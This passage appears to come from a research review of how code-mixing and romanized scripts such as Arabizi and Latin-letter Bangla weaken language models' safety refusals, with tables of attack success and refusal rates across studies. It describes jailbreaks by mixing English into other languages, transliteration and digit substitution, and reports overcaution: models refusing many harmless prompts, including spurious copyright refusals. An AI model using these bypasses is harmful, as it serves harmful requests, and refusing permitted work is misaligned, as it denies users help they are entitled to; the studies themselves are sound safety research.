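| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.3% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 25.5% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 26.2% | 17.1% |

All five models deflected less when prompts mixed English with an African language than when they used the African language alone, presumably because the models understood the mixed prompts better. Attack success still fell slightly on four of them. Mixed prompts were about one point more successful than English prompts against the two GPT models and less successful against the other three. Of the twelve models with complete results for the mixed prompts, ten deflected less than they did on the African-language versions, and attack success fell on eight.

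Gemini 3.1 is a large exception. It deflected 59.9% of the prompts in the African languages but only 9.0% of the mixed prompts. Its refusals rose from 37.4% to 64.2% and its harmful answers from 2.7% to 26.8%, so the prompts it no longer deflected were split almost evenly between the two. The model resembles the hypothetical model C described earlier, whose poor comprehension kept its attack success low.

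Some of Gemini 3.1's deflections may have had a cause other than language, because it also deflected 21.9% of the benchmark's harmful prompts in English, compared with an average of 6.1% for all models. Unlike Gemini 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 deflected mixed prompts more often than prompts in the African languages, by over 20 points, although the English words should have made the mixed prompts easier to understand.

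Most of the other changes in attack success are under four points, and the judge's errors could easily be that large. Three native speakers per language labelled a total of 1,500 answers that five of the models gave to African-language prompts. The judge, again GPT-4.1, agreed with the majority label in 65.1% of cases, ranging from 57.0% in Amharic to 79.8% in Swahili. The study has no equivalent check for the mixed prompts. The results are good evidence that mixing in English usually reduces deflection, but too noisy to show whether it makes most models slightly safer or slightly less safe.

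### Prompts written by bilingual participants

In both studies, a language model produced the first draft of the mixed text. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) instead collected over 20,000 different prompts from participants at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. The participants tried to get image generators to produce harmful or offensive pictures and could write in whatever language they preferred. About a fifth of the prompts switch language within a sentence.

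The researchers translated the non-English parts of the mixed prompts with Google Translate, then ran the original and translated versions through two automatic filters, Google's guard model ShieldGemma and Perspective API.

| Filter's decision | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |
| Flagged only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Flagged only when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
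| Passed in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasize that the 2.13% makes up about 39% of everything ShieldGemma flagged in English, which is a serious gap for a filter meant to catch the same content in any language. The reverse was also common, as about 32% of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in mixed form passed in English. For example, it rated a request for an image of a man holding *igiya*, the Hausa word for rope, as unsafe, but rated the same request as safe when it used the English word.

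Overall, ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English and 4.90% in mixed form, and the difference for Perspective API was smaller. The filters were inconsistent, but they flagged mixed text only slightly less often. Some of the inconsistency may come from the translations, and the study did not test how often simply rewording an English prompt changes a filter's decision.

Filter flags are also an imperfect measure of harm in this collection, because the organizers encouraged participants to write prompts that looked innocent but produced harmful images. A filter that checks only the text would miss many of these prompts in any language. The experiment tested filters, so it does not show whether a chatbot would have refused the mixed prompts.

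### Tests by governments and developers

Government institutes have begun to test safety in many languages, but mostly one language at a time. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by institutes in Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, with results within roughly 10% to 15% of the English results.

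Vij and colleagues warn that English names left in a translated prompt create mixed text and make the safety test less effective. Treating mixed text as a flaw makes sense when comparing whole languages, but many bilingual users normally write this way. The models in this exercise also mixed languages in their answers, in every language tested except English and French.

A later exercise tested two AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one agent behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in about 14% to 35%. They found no consistent pattern across languages. Some of the text was mixed because translators left programming keywords in English and translated the names of tools only where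 local programmers would. The institutes did not compare mixed text with unmixed text, so the effect of mixing on safety remains unknown.

Developers publish some results by language in system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests. According to *Section 8*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences across seven languages. A model that responds well in each of two languages may still respond badly when a user mixes them, and it is unclear whether developers test for this separately.

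## English words inside another language's grammar

When fluent speakers wrote or checked the mixed prompts, mixing in English changed attack success by only a few percentage points on most models. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, report larger average rises, of 21 to 58 points, from text prompts that combine English with one other language. Their preprint, which was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, also tries to explain the rise by measuring which words influence a model's answer.

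### Ten languages and three small models

Each mixed prompt takes its grammar and about 60% of its words from one language, called the matrix language, and the rest of its words from English. A harmless request in this style might be "¿Cómo puedo renew mi passport antes del trip?", with five Spanish words and three English ones. The matrix languages are Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

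The study used 814 general prompts on subjects such as corruption, extremism and violence, and about 300 culture-specific prompts on matters that are sensitive in one region, such as caste discrimination in Hindi-speaking areas. The team sent both sets to three open models and asked GPT-4o whether each answer broke norms of cultural respect, safety or neutrality. Many of the published examples are leading questions about a group of people, and the harmful answer accepts the prejudice in the question. "Attack success" in this study therefore often means a prejudiced answer rather than help with a crime.

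| Model | General prompts, English | General prompts, mixed | Culture-specific, English | Culture-specific, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.19% | 67.58% | 36.63% | 68.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.84% | 49.08% | 74.79% | 84.08% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.24% | 72.07% | 74.16% | 84.66% |

These averages come from the preprint's table, and the figures in its text differ slightly. For phi-4B on general prompts, the text gives a rise from 9.46% to 69.08%. *A Two-Way Street* repeats this as a rise from 9% to 69% without mentioning that it applies only to phi-4B. That model had the largest increase of the three, while Llama's rate did not double.

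The rate of harmful answers rose less on the culture-specific prompts, mainly because it was already high. Llama and Mistral gave harmful answers to about three quarters of these prompts in plain English, so mixing could add 26 percentage points at most. These two models' harmful answers on local subjects therefore have little to do with code-switching.

Banerjee and colleagues' table gives little support for their suggestion that languages distant from English, such as Arabic, Bengali and Japanese, show some of the most dramatic changes. Averaged over the three models, the largest rise on general prompts was in German (56 points), a close relative of English, and the smallest were in Korean (35) and Chinese (36). The rise also varied by model. Mixing with Portuguese added 69 points on Mistral and 6 on Llama.

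### What changed besides the mixing

The study compares mixed prompts with English ones and has no results for prompts written entirely in Hindi, German or the other matrix languages. If a model is unsafe in plain Hindi, a Hindi-English prompt will look more dangerous than an English one even if mixing itself has no effect.

Research on hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, shows that comparing mixed-language prompts only with English ones can mislead. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), Llama 3.1 gave answers free of invented facts to 86.4% of English questions, 24.4% of Hindi-English ones and 24.2% of Hindi ones. The fall from English was about 62 points in both cases, so leaving out the plain Hindi result could make mixing look like the cause. Safety may behave differently, but Ceccatelli and colleagues, who included single-language baselines, found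 that mixing English into European languages barely raised average attack success. They used spoken prompts and tested other models, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Banerjee and colleagues compare an English question and answer with a pair in which both mix languages. When Song and colleagues tested these two changes separately on GPT-4o, around half or more of the effect depended on asking for a mixed-language answer. Users who mix languages often get mixed answers, so the combined test is realistic, but it can't show how much of the rise comes from mixing languages in the question.

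The script also differs. The published Hindi and Bengali examples are in Latin letters, so those prompts are romanized as well as mixed. The team generated the prompts by rule and doesn't report having native speakers check whether they sound natural, so the quality of the mixing is uncertain. One example, a harmless question about tourism in Japanese culture, is actually Hindi mixed with English. The mistake may be limited to this example, but it leaves some doubt about what the "Japanese" prompts contained.

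### How far to trust the size of the rise

Each English rate on the general prompts is a multiple of 1/74, which suggests 74 prompts per language, and the full set of 814 is eleven times 74. If so, Llama's rises in Spanish and Portuguese, both under six points, amount to about four answers each and could easily be chance. Most of the mixed rates are not multiples of 1/74, so they probably come from a different number of answers, and the preprint doesn't explain why. The culture-specific sets seem to be smaller still, since the Hindi rates in English (45%, 80% and 75%) would fit as few as 20 prompts.

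GPT-4o alone judged whether answers were harmful. Native speakers checked a sample of answers to the Hindi and Bengali mixed prompts, and their consensus differed from GPT-4o's label 16.7% of the time for Hindi and 20.0% for Bengali. The preprint does not report whether GPT-4o was too strict or too lenient, or how accurate it was in English. If, in the worst case, GPT-4o wrongly marked 20% of all answers to mixed prompts as harmful and made no such mistakes in English, the corrected rates for mixed general prompts would be about 48% for phi-4B and 52% for Mistral, still far above their English rates. Llama's would be 29%, about the same as in English.

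The judge also had to label every answer as either harmful or not, even if the answer was confused. Cohere Labs needed a separate "confused" label for many of Tiny Aya's answers to mixed prompts. Some of the answers that Banerjee and colleagues print seem confused too. In one, Mistral translates "vandalizing" in brackets as *vikasit karna*, which is Hindi for "to develop".

All three models are small, and larger ones seem to handle mixed text better. Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, tested 19 models on romanized instructions that mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. They created three levels of mixing and had native speakers rate how natural the text was. Average accuracy over seven tasks was lower with the heaviest mixing than in English, by 7.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 (68.7% to 61.2%) and by 17.5 points for a Mistral model with 3 billion parameters.

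Of the seven tasks, recognizing toxic text had among the lowest accuracy. This result does not measure attack success, because the task asks a model to classify text. It is also of little use for judging the effect of the degree of mixing. By the index that Das and colleagues use, the toxicity items had 81% to 98% of their English words replaced at every level, including the one meant to be light.

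A model that reads mixed-language text better does not necessarily answer more safely. In the most relevant test of newer models, by Zhou and colleagues, mixing English with Chinese or Spanish raised no model's rate of harmful answers by more than 15 percentage points. The rise of more than 50 points found in particular small models should therefore not be expected in general.

### Measuring how much each word counts

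To explain the harmful answers, Banerjee and colleagues estimate how much each word of a prompt contributed to the output, an approach called attribution. They use a standard method called integrated gradients.

1. Start with a blank input, in which neutral values replace the numbers that represent each token.
2. Change the blank input into the real one in many small steps.
3. At each step, measure how much a tiny change in each token would alter the model's score for the output.
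4. Add up these measurements for each token, weighted by how far the token's values have moved.

The result divides the total change in the score among the tokens. If an answer's score is 0.1 with the blank input and 0.9 with the real one, the tokens' contributions add up to 0.8. A token that makes the answer less likely gets a negative contribution.

Raw contributions are hard to compare between two sentences, so the team ranks the words in each prompt by influence and scores each word as the inverse of its rank. The most influential word scores 1, the second 1/2 and the fifth 1/5. Saliency drift is a word's score in the English prompt minus its counterpart's score in the mixed prompt. A positive drift means the word ranks lower after mixing.

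Suppose the two prompts are "How do I renew my passport?" and its Hindi-English version, "main apna passport renew kaise karun?" The ranks below are invented for illustration.

| English word | Word in mixed prompt | Rank in English | Rank when mixed | Saliency drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passport | passport | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| renew | renew | 2 | 4 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25 |
| how | kaise | 3 | 2 | 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17 |
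| my | apna | 4 | 5 | 1/4 − 1/5 = 0.05 |
| I | main | 5 | 6 | 1/5 − 1/6 = 0.03 |

"Renew" loses the most influence here, although it is the same English word in both prompts. "Do" and *karun*, which take the remaining ranks, have no exact counterparts. The team then adds a constant (0.17 in this example) to every drift so that the lowest becomes zero, and draws a word cloud in which bigger words have lost more influence.

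The score depends heavily on the top few ranks. Falling from first to second place produces a drift of 0.5, while falling from tenth to twentieth produces only 0.05. Tokenization could also affect the score, because a word that splits into several tokens has its influence spread over them, and each may rank lower. The preprint does not explain how it combines the tokens of a split word or how it matches words when the two sentences have different structures.

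### Words that signal harm lose influence

In the preprint's main example, which uses Mistral with scores scaled from 0 to 1, the score of the word for damage falls from 0.92 in English to 0.33 in Hindi (*nuksan*). The score of "immigrants" falls from 0.87 to 0.41 even though the word stays in English in the mixed prompt, so an unfamiliar word cannot be the whole explanation. The score of the neutral word "sites" barely changes (0.51 and 0.52). However, the English score of 0.79 is for "waste" in the text but for "deface" in the accompanying table, so the two questions may not be exact translations.

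Banerjee and colleagues then sort the general prompts by outcome. When the answer to the English prompt was safe but the answer to the mixed prompt was harmful, the word clouds show that words signalling hostility or danger fell sharply in rank. The ranks changed little when both answers were harmful or both were safe. Too few prompts went from harmful in English to safe when mixed to analyse. The team concludes that mixing weakens the signal of harm, so the model no longer detects the harm.

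The pattern is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish cause. Attribution measures a word's influence on a particular output, and in the first group the outputs differ. A refusal that objects to a stereotype depends on the words that express it, while an answer that goes along with the question depends more on the question's topic. The stereotype words could therefore lose influence because the answer changed, even if the model detected the harm equally well in both versions. The stable ranks in the other two groups also fit this explanation, because the kind of answer stays the same there. The evidence also consists of word clouds and selected examples, without average drifts or a statistical test.

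The prompts that drew harmful answers in both forms count against a simple version of the theory, because their harmful words kept their influence and the models still did not refuse. Other research on Hindi-English prompts with informal phonetic spelling has also found that models can understand a harmful request well and still answer it. Measuring a model's internal activations tests more directly whether it detects harm.

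### Translating only some of the words

In another experiment, the team translated only a few words of each English question into the matrix language and told the model to answer in mixed language. In one version they translated the words that contributed most to the question's toxicity score, and in another they translated more neutral words. The figures below are for Mistral.

| Question | Harmful answers, Bengali | Harmful answers, Spanish |
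|---|---|---|
| Fully mixed | 64% | 76% |
| English, most toxic word translated | 28% | 51% |
| English, two most toxic words translated | 18% | 39% |

Translating up to six toxic words made little further difference. Translating neutral words instead gave an average of 64% to 65% across all ten languages, close to the 72% for fully mixed questions.

Translating the toxic words had less effect than translating the words around them, which suggests that toxic words don't lose their influence simply because they are in another language. Banerjee and colleagues infer that the surrounding words matter more because the model needs that context to recognize harmful intent. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave more harmful answers when the harmful content was in Spanish than when only the words asking for it were. The two studies used different models and kinds of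 request, so neither pattern is likely to hold everywhere.

The experiment also lacks a control in which the question stays entirely in English and only the answer must be mixed. Mistral gave harmful answers to 18% of general prompts when both question and answer were in English. Without the control, it is unclear how much of the increase to about 65% comes from a few neutral words in the question and how much from the instruction to answer in mixed language. Misreading may also contribute. In one printed answer, Mistral treats *bhoy*, Bengali for "fear", as part of the name of a religious gathering and makes up a practice to go with it.

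Banerjee and colleagues suggest that selectively translating high-risk words could be a defence. The Bengali result is encouraging, since 18% is slightly below the 20% for the English originals. In Spanish, however, the rate with two translated words was still about twice the English rate of 19%. The test also started from English questions, whereas a defence for bilingual users would have to handle prompts that already mix languages.

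## Arabic written in Latin letters

Banerjee and colleagues' results cannot separate the effect of romanization from that of mixing languages. Tests in Arabic come closer, because the same request can be written in Arabic or Latin letters without changing the language.

### Chat spelling and formal transliteration

Formal transliteration follows fixed rules. In the Buckwalter scheme, which linguists use on computers, each Arabic letter has exactly one Latin counterpart, so software can restore the original spelling. Other schemes use accented letters and serve mainly learners, librarians and scholars. People spell Arabizi by ear. It began on phones that did not properly support Arabic script, and it replaces some Arabic letters with digits that look similar, such as 3 for ع and 7 for ح.

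| Written form | "Good morning" |
|---|---|
| Arabic script | صباح الخير |
| Buckwalter transliteration | SbAH Alxyr |
| Transliteration with accents | ṣbāḥ al-ẖyr |
| Arabizi, as an Egyptian might write it | saba7 el 5eir |
| Arabizi, as a Moroccan might write it | sba7 lkhir |

Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, so a letter-by-letter transliteration lacks them too. Arabizi usually includes some of them, and its spelling depends on the writer's dialect. For *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues asked speakers from five countries to spell everyday words in Arabizi. For قديم ("old"), 18 of 29 Tunisian spellings were *9dim*, while 9 of 14 Lebanese ones were *adim*. The digit 8 can stand for a "gh" sound in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia, but for "h" in Algeria and Morocco. Most words had one dominant spelling, but the researchers cite an earlier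 count of 69 spellings of "God willing" in Algerian comments.

People use Arabizi mostly to write dialect. Keleg and colleagues left Modern Standard Arabic out of the sentences they collected because Arabizi versions would probably look unnatural. Some of their participants, especially in Egypt, have stopped using Arabizi, while a few others type Arabic only in Arabizi. Researchers still need to study how much Arabic speakers use it with language models.

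### The first test

Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests in English. They had GPT-3.5 translate the requests into standard Arabic and proofread the results. They then used fixed rules to convert the Arabic into accented transliteration and into chat spelling, both with and without digits.

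They also read the answers themselves, because odd spellings can produce answers that software would misjudge. For example, one model wrote about an Egyptian desert when asked about making a bomb. In the table below, refusals include answers that only advised against the request, and deflections include answers that only translated the request or put it back into Arabic script.

| Model and written form | Refusal | Deflection | Harmful answer |
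|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 99.04% | 0.58% | 0.38% |
| GPT-4, standard Arabic | 95.20% | 2.31% | 2.50% |
| GPT-4, chat spelling with digits | 17.11% | 79.42% | 3.46% |
| GPT-4, chat spelling without digits | 32.31% | 57.50% | 10.19% |
| GPT-4, transliteration | 35.77% | 52.11% | 12.12% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, English | 99.61% | 0.38% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, standard Arabic | 99.23% | 0.58% | 0.19% |
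| Claude 3 Sonnet, chat spelling with digits | 44.81% | 53.47% | 1.92% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, chat spelling without digits | 60.77% | 34.61% | 4.62% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, transliteration | 90.19% | 7.12% | 2.88% |

Where the models no longer refused, they mostly deflected. Harmful answers also increased, but their overall rates stayed low partly because the models understood the prompts poorly. Counting only refusals and harmful answers, about 3% of GPT-4's responses were harmful in standard Arabic, 17% in chat spelling with digits, 24% in chat spelling without digits and 25% in transliteration. For Claude, the share was 0.2% in standard Arabic and between 3% and 7% in the three Latin forms.

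GPT-4's highest rate came from transliteration, which native speakers rarely use with each other. The chat spelling is not very natural either. The study's rules turn "good morning" into *9ba7 al7'yr* with digits and *sbah alkhyr* without them. Both versions lack the short vowels, and in the five countries that Keleg and colleagues studied, participants always wrote the first letter as *s* or *ss* rather than 9. The models might therefore have understood ordinary Arabizi better, but it's hard to predict whether that would have led to more refusals or more harmful answers.

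Part of the effect may come from the digits rather than from Arabic. When the team replaced letters with digits in the English requests, GPT-4's refusals fell from 99.04% to 68.46% and its harmful answers rose to 3.46%, the same rate as for Arabic chat spelling with digits.

Standard Arabic looks safe in this test, but the requests were direct translations of well-known English ones. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 801 prompts that people had prepared in Arabic, using eight attack strategies. Most of the models failed on half of the unsafe prompts.

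### The word-association explanation

Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest that models have learned to connect particular word forms with particular responses. Their main evidence is that Claude refused a transliterated request for a blog post encouraging friendship and love, saying it couldn't reproduce copyrighted material. It wrote the post when they asked in English or in Arabic script. The copyright reply tended to appear when a verb such as "write" or "create" accompanied a noun such as "article", "book" or "program". Such replies made up at least 14% of Claude's refusals in transliteration, and they are weak evidence that Claude had recognized the harm in a request.

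The team also saw GPT-4 introduce itself as a Google assistant when it refused some requests about false information. These requests were in standard Arabic, so the behavior does not depend on Latin letters.

To test the idea, the researchers changed the wording of the prompts that had triggered the copyright reply, and harmful answers rose from 1.67% to 14.17%. The same kind of change to other prompts raised the rate from zero to 5.06%. This fits the hypothesis, but the second group contained only prompts that Claude had originally refused, while the first also included some it had misunderstood or answered, so the groups differed from the start in more than their wording. The researchers also speculate that an input filter produces the copyright reply, which they could not check from outside. Another possibility is that accented Arabic text appears mainly in scholarly books, so Claude mistook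 the request for a quotation.

A different experiment suggests that poor comprehension was part of the problem. The team told GPT-4 to convert each transliterated prompt to Arabic script and translate it into English before answering, paying attention to how the words sound and which words usually go together. Refusals rose from 35.77% to 83.26%, while harmful answers fell from 12.12% to 0.77%. GPT-4 evidently could refuse most of these requests once it understood them. But the team reports no matching test on harmless requests, and when Ceccatelli and colleagues gave GPT-4o a similar instruction, it refused most of the harmless requests they tested.

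### Two refusal rates

Al Ghanim and colleagues expected the best remedy to be adversarial training in standard Arabic, which would include prompts designed to get around refusals. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested a simpler version in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, training five open models on ordinary refusals in standard Arabic. Two of the models, ALLaM and Fanar, are built mainly for Arabic, while the other three, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, are multilingual. They measured the share of benign prompts that each model refuses (B) and the share of harmful prompts that it refuses (H).

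ALLaM's results show why both are needed. When the team trained it only on refusals, H rose from 86.0% to 100% within ten training steps, but B rose from 19.3% to 99.9% because the model had learned to refuse almost everything.

The team then mixed refusals with helpful answers to harmless requests. The harmful prompts came from an English collection machine-translated into standard Arabic. The researchers compared versions on 12,077 human-written prompts from the Arabic benchmark that *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025) introduced. For each model, they chose the version with the lowest B among those with H of at least 90%. For four models, this version's training data was 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals, and for Fanar it was 80% helpful answers and 20% refusals.

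The chosen versions reached H of 90–93% with B of 14–23%. The range for H is narrow partly because of the selection rule, and Fanar's H averaged slightly under 90% when the team repeated its training. B fell for ALLaM and halved for Fanar, from 28.8% to 14.0%, but more than doubled for the other three models.

Preference training then lowered both rates for Qwen 7B, to a B of 13.7% and an H of 89.5%, and raised both for Llama, to 31.3% and 96.2%. Which result is better depends on the use, because a general assistant needs a low B, while a higher one may be acceptable in a moderation service.

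### Arabizi before the training

Zbib and colleagues used a separate set of 730 prompts for other kinds of writing. Of these, 210 were harmful, and about half of the harmless ones dealt with sensitive subjects. Translation software produced the Egyptian and Levantine versions, and GPT-4o-mini produced the Arabizi. The table gives B and then H for each original model.

| Model | Standard Arabic (B / H) | Egyptian (B / H) | Levantine (B / H) | Arabizi (B / H) |
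|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 10.8% / 94.8% | 31.3% / 95.2% | 17.1% / 94.8% | 45.0% / 70.0% |
| Fanar | 5.8% / 93.3% | 7.7% / 88.1% | 5.2% / 88.1% | 3.3% / 43.8% |
| Llama | 16.0% / 94.3% | 24.8% / 86.7% | 22.1% / 88.6% | 49.6% / 83.8% |
| Qwen 3B | 6.0% / 86.2% | 8.3% / 71.4% | 5.8% / 78.1% | 14.6% / 22.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 4.0% / 88.6% | 7.5% / 73.8% | 5.6% / 77.1% | 8.3% / 30.0% |

Llama does best on Arabizi by H alone, but it also refuses half of the harmless prompts. The difference between H and B measures how well a model tells the two kinds of prompt apart. Fanar has the largest difference, at about 41 percentage points, followed by Llama at 34. Qwen 3B hardly distinguishes them, at 8 points. In standard Arabic, all five models score between 78 and 88 points.

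The changes are smaller in dialect, with differences of 62 to 80 points in Egyptian and 67 to 83 in Levantine. But both Qwen models' refusal rates for harmful prompts were still about 15 points lower in Egyptian than in standard Arabic, and ALLaM refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in Egyptian.

Unnatural wording may account for some of the fall in refusals of Arabizi prompts. Two annotators rated 22 of 30 Arabizi samples as natural or mostly natural, six as understandable but unnatural, and two as invalid or changed in meaning. Egyptian and Levantine each scored 27 out of 30. But the study also included Arabic-script prompts with artificial noise, which received the same ratings as the Arabizi, and the models still refused 73% to 92% of the harmful ones. Unnatural wording alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the much larger fall for Arabizi.

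The refusal labels are also less reliable for Arabizi. They came from an automated judge, Qwen3Guard, which matched the final human labels for 77.5% of the Arabizi answers checked, compared with 87.5% to 95% for the other forms. The two human annotators agreed with each other on only 75% of the Arabizi answers. Even if the judge had missed a refusal in 22.5% of the answers to harmful prompts, H would be about 45% for Qwen 3B, 53% for Qwen 7B and 66% for Fanar, still far below their rates in standard Arabic. For ALLaM, an error that large could account for nearly all of the drop in H from standard Arabic to Arabizi.

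Other Arabic safety tests have similar problems. Abed and colleagues found that automated judges, including GPT-4o, performed poorly compared with human annotators. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic models, describes a human check that found many false positives in an earlier evaluation that had rated models much less safe in Arabic than in English.

### How far the training carries over

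The trained versions refused more harmful Arabizi prompts than the originals in all five cases, but none reached 90%, and three stayed below 55%.

| Model | H on AraSafe, before and after | H on Arabizi, before and after | B on Arabizi, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 86.2% → 92.3% | 70.0% → 74.8% | 45.0% → 43.3% |
| Fanar | 74.7% → 90.0% | 43.8% → 53.3% | 3.3% → 2.5% |
| Llama | 79.6% → 92.8% | 83.8% → 88.6% | 49.6% → 57.1% |
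| Qwen 3B | 71.1% → 92.8% | 22.9% → 34.8% | 14.6% → 19.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 69.9% → 92.4% | 30.0% → 43.3% | 8.3% → 11.2% |

AraSafe, which is mostly standard Arabic, and the Arabizi set contain different prompts, so their absolute rates are not directly comparable. Relative reductions are fairer to compare. The training reduced the number of harmful prompts that a model did not refuse by between 44% and 75% on AraSafe and by between 15% and 30% on the Arabizi set.

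Llama's result is a doubtful example of transfer. Its refusals of harmful Arabizi prompts rose by 4.8 points, but its refusals of harmless ones rose by 7.5, so it became more cautious without getting better at recognizing harm. In the other four models, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts (H and B) widened. ALLaM's refusals of harmful prompts also rose by 4.8 points, which is only about ten prompts, and the judge's errors make the exact size of all these gains uncertain.

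### Missing refusals and poor comprehension

Qwen 3B's original H of 22.9% on Arabizi does not mean that the other 77% of its answers were harmful. Zbib and colleagues had annotators examine 44 answers, drawn from all the written forms, that failed to refuse a harmful prompt effectively. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine combined a refusal with other material or let some harmful content through, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe. Only ten of the 44 were to Arabizi prompts, too few for a separate breakdown.

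The confused share is probably higher in Arabizi. In *Nile-Chat*, Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025) tested many models on multiple-choice questions in Egyptian Arabic, written in both Arabic and Latin script. The models included the versions of ALLaM and Qwen 7B that Zbib and colleagues started from. The table compares these two with Nile-Chat, which Shang and colleagues trained for both scripts. Guessing would score 50% on the practical questions, which cover everyday physical tasks, and 25% on the reading questions.

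| Model | Practical, Arabic script | Practical, Latin script | Reading, Arabic script | Reading, Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 58.0% | 51.9% | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| ALLaM | 66.1% | 53.1% | 39.5% | 25.1% |
| Nile-Chat 12B | 70.7% | 65.1% | 48.0% | 41.7% |

In Latin script, Qwen 7B and ALLaM did little better than guessing on the questions. Yet Qwen 7B refused 30% of harmful Arabizi prompts, while ALLaM refused 70%. When text is unfamiliar, Qwen 7B may mostly attempt an answer and ALLaM may often refuse, which would also explain why ALLaM refused 45% of the harmless prompts. However, the questions are harder than recognizing the topic of a request, and both models must pick up at least some of the meaning, because they still refused harmful Arabizi prompts more often than harmless ones.

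Nile-Chat's scores show that training can greatly improve comprehension of Arabizi. About a quarter of its training data at every stage, including the preference training meant to improve safety, was in Latin script. Much of this text was Arabic that Claude had transliterated, so it may lack the variety of spellings people use. Shang and colleagues tested understanding, translation and transliteration, but not whether the model also refuses harmful requests in Arabizi more reliably. Zbib and colleagues suspect that using only standard Arabic for the harmful examples limited the transfer, but they did not train a comparison model on Arabizi written by native speakers.

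## Bangla, Hindi and Urdu in Latin letters

Zbib and colleagues found that models refused fewer harmful requests in Arabizi than in standard Arabic. Results for South Asian languages conflict. In *BanglaShield*, models missed more harmful requests when the Bangla was in Latin letters. But Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found in *IndicJR* that attacks succeeded much less often on romanized text in 12 languages, including Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Much of the conflict depends on which answers the researchers counted as failures.

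### One Bangla request in three forms

The *BanglaShield* test set has 2,049 prompts, of which 698 are safe and 1,351 are unsafe, labeled "offensive", "harmful" or "severe". Offensive prompts insult or discriminate without asking for harmful help, harmful prompts ask for help that poses a low or medium risk, and severe prompts ask for help that poses a high risk. Each prompt was originally in Bangla script. A language model transliterated it into Latin letters to make a second version. A program made a third, mixed version by replacing an average of 40% of the original's words with words from English, Hindi or Urdu, so most of the words in this version are still in Bangla script.

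Nobody checked these versions by hand. One safe prompt contains a complaint about a product and the question "Bikretar kache kibhabe sohayota chaibo?" ("How should I ask the seller for help?"). In its mixed version, the English word "for" replaces *sohayota* ("help"), so the question no longer makes sense.

Six models sorted every prompt into the four levels. In a separate test, they answered the unsafe prompts. Two language models judged the answers, and a third settled disagreements. An appropriate answer to an offensive prompt is useful or safe. An appropriate answer to a harmful or severe prompt is a refusal, a safe redirection or information that only reduces harm.

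| Model | Unsafe labelled safe, Bangla script | Unsafe labelled safe, romanized | Unsafe labelled safe, mixed | Appropriate answers, Bangla script | Appropriate answers, romanized | Appropriate answers, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 49.1% | 47.3% | 80.1% | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 60.7% | 46.8% | 79.2% | 69.8% | 77.1% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 87.8% | 57.9% | 78.5% | 59.1% | 74.9% |
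| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 61.2% | 55.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 54.4% | 37.7% | 87.3% | 80.1% | 87.9% |
| TigerLLM | 47.6% | 67.4% | 49.6% | 72.2% | 59.9% | 73.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 63.4% | 49.1% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 77.0% |

Every model did worse on romanized text by both measures, although Gemma's results changed little. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, refused to write a misleading script about a political candidate when the request was in Bangla letters, but wrote it when the request was in Latin letters. Mixing had a much smaller effect, and for some models it slightly improved the results.

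The 47.0% figure for Bangla script is probably too high an estimate of the danger the models miss, because prompts were labelled by their category in the source, not reviewed individually. XSafety, a multilingual safety collection, supplies 520 of the unsafe test prompts. The labelling rules treat all its prompts about mental health and "prompt leaking" (getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions) as harmful.

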